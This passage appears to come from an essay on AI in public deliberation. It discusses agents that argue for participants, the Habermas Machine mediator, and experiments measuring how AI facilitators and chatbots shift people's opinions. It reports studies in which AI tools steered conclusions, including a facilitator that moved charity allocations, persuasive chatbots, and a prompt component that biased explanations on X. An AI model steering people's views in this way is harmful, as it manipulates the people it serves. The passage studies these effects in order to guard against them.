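People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Stating preferences in numbers also helped, as did speaking later. Agents based on a Claude model had more influence than those based on the four other models, and agents based on a Mistral model had less. Telling an agent to be more analytical made no significant difference.

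Sanders and Young described the same unequal influence in human groups, but with different causes. The agents communicated only in text and under aliases, so they could not defer to anyone's accent or job title. But a participant who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better model, would have had an advantage. Organisers could remove two of these advantages by giving all agents the same model and the same word limit. They would find it harder to stop people from telling their agents never to compromise. Of the human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

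An agent also can't change its owner's mind while the owner is absent from the discussion. The participants' own preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after their agents had spoken for them. The difference is small, and some of the change in both cases may come from people answering inconsistently, because no group answered twice without a discussion in between. Still, the organisers of a jury want people to reconsider their views, and an agent that repeats an opinion its owner gave ten minutes earlier makes that less likely.

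### When the tool moves the opinions it measures

AI can also help people deliberate without speaking for them. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a review that shares several authors with the original study, describes how it works. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, perhaps 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the machine counts the predicted rankings like votes in a ranked-choice election. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the machine produces a revised version in the same way.

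Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The machine first weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but gave minority views more weight after the round of criticism. The designers could change this weighting by altering how the machine counts the predicted votes, and Tessler and colleagues see that as an advantage. It also means a technical setting hides a choice about whose views count most, much as an accuracy figure hides a developer's view of false alarms.

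A mediator of this kind mainly saves the organisers' time. Participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops (*Habermolt*, 2026).

A more serious concern is that the mediator may influence what people conclude. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide real money between charities. In the larger of their two experiments, groups discussed some choices with an AI facilitator and others without one. The facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but it shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt it included everyone, although participation was no more equal. They also trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitator influenced the result, so asking them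 whether the process felt fair would not have revealed the problem.

These were five-minute chats between strangers who knew that agreement would give their group more say over the money. A jury that has spent days on a subject may be harder to influence, but even a small shift in opinion can change a constitution. Under the rule Huang and colleagues used, a statement with 82% agreement in both groups scores 0.67 and is left out. If a facilitator raised agreement to 87% in both groups, it would score 0.76 and be included.

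#### How far one conversation can shift an opinion

An AI interviewer has each participant's full attention, and a chatbot with that attention can change people's opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up over eight weeks. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The quiet arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

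Velez and colleagues take this as a reason to worry less about persuasion in everyday life, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. But people who join a consultation have already agreed to discuss the topic, so a biased interviewer would be in a position more like the persuasive chatbot's.

Most interviewers would not be trying to persuade anyone, so the 21-point effect shows what a badly designed or dishonest tool could do, not what usually happens. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which a model told to argue for one side changed people's views, while an informative conversation without that instruction had no measurable effect. The instructions are therefore the first thing to check, and even a small part of them can matter. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that a feature that explains posts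 on the social network X leaned towards the pro-life side on abortion, and traces this to one component of the prompt.

People may also be less guarded with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. This is a handicap for an AI interviewer that is meant to draw out objections.

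Some of the risk comes from how much an AI can say. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to writing at human speed and length. An AI interviewer should therefore ask short questions and leave the evidence to independently checked materials. The AI facilitator in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) organised the discussion without making recommendations, but its messages were still much longer than a human facilitator's, and participants found it more distracting.

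Organisers can measure any remaining influence by randomly giving some participants a plain questionnaire and comparing their answers with everyone else's. They could also survey everyone again later, though this would detect only some of the influence that had faded and none that had lasted. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of a persuasive conversation's immediate effect remained after a month.

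### From a verdict to an instruction

One finding from the UK juries was that explanation matters where people can act on it. The cases above suggest how a developer could apply this finding to a language model that tells people about automated decisions, and where doing so could go wrong.

The developer should ask about specific situations, because general principles hide disagreement. The jurors' votes depended heavily on the context, yet nearly everyone would probably agree with the general statement that an AI should explain its decisions. That statement would easily pass the group-aware threshold, and a model trained on it would treat a kidney patient and a rejected job applicant the same way.

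Votes on specific cases aren't enough either. From the votes alone, a developer might conclude that explanation matters in recruitment and policing but not in healthcare. That rule would fail patients who could use the reasons, such as someone refused a place on a weight-loss programme. The jurors' reasons lead to a better rule, which might read:

> When you tell someone about a decision that affects them, consider whether they could use the reasons to improve a later application, change their behaviour or challenge the decision. If they could, or if you are unsure, give the main reasons and say what they can do next. Otherwise, start with the result and what happens now, and give the reasons if they ask. Only give reasons that the decision record supports. If nobody can trace the reasons, say so, and explain how to reach a person who can review the decision. Always give the information the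 law requires.

The demand for truthful reasons comes from the data scientists at the ICO's roundtables, not from the jurors. The drafter added the words "or if you are unsure" because including an unnecessary paragraph does less harm than leaving out a necessary one, when it doesn't reduce accuracy. A developer should label each part with its source, so that nobody mistakes the drafter's choices for the public's.

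The instruction also leaves out the trade-off the jurors voted on. A model that writes letters to patients can't make the hospital's diagnostic system more accurate or easier to explain. Whoever buys that system has to choose between accuracy and explanation, and the jurors' votes on Systems A, B and C are relevant to that choice. A model advising a hospital on that choice would need a separate instruction, such as to state how many extra errors each option would cause.

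To train a model by Anthropic's method, the developer would reword the instruction as a choice between responses, such as "Choose the response that gives reasons the person can use, when there are any". The test cases should include at least one that the jurors never considered.

| Person | Can they use the reasons? | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected job applicant | Yes, in the next application | Give the main reasons and what to improve |
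| Person facing prosecution | Yes, to challenge the decision or change their behaviour | Give the reasons and explain how to challenge the decision |
| Patient matched with a kidney | Hardly | Give the result and next steps, and reasons on request |
| Patient refused a weight-loss programme (not a jury case) | Yes, to qualify later or appeal | Give the reasons and both routes |

A model could do well on three of these four cases by explaining everything. Let $x_1$ be how often it volunteers reasons when people can use them, and $x_0$ how often it does so when they can't. If $x_1$ is 95% and $x_0$ is 90%, the model has learned to explain but has hardly learned to limit its explanations to cases where people can use them. The difference $x_1 - x_0$ measures how well it has learned that limit, and it should be large.

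The developer should also find out whether the rule depends on how the organisers framed the question. Different groups could judge the same letters after reading the scenario from the point of view of a patient who got a kidney, a patient the system passed over, or the hospital. The passed-over patient is the hardest case for the rule, because they may want to challenge the decision and so could use the reasons after all. If people's judgements change with the point of view, the instruction should distinguish between the two patients instead of referring to kidney matching in general.

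Finally, experts should judge the same letters, which none of the companies' studies had them do. Transplant doctors, data protection lawyers and AI developers could each rank the letters separately, before seeing what the public chose. This would add little to the cost of an online study and would at least compare the groups' first reactions. A full paired comparison would also require both groups to deliberate. The participants should then see the final wording and letters written by the trained model, and say whether this is what they meant.
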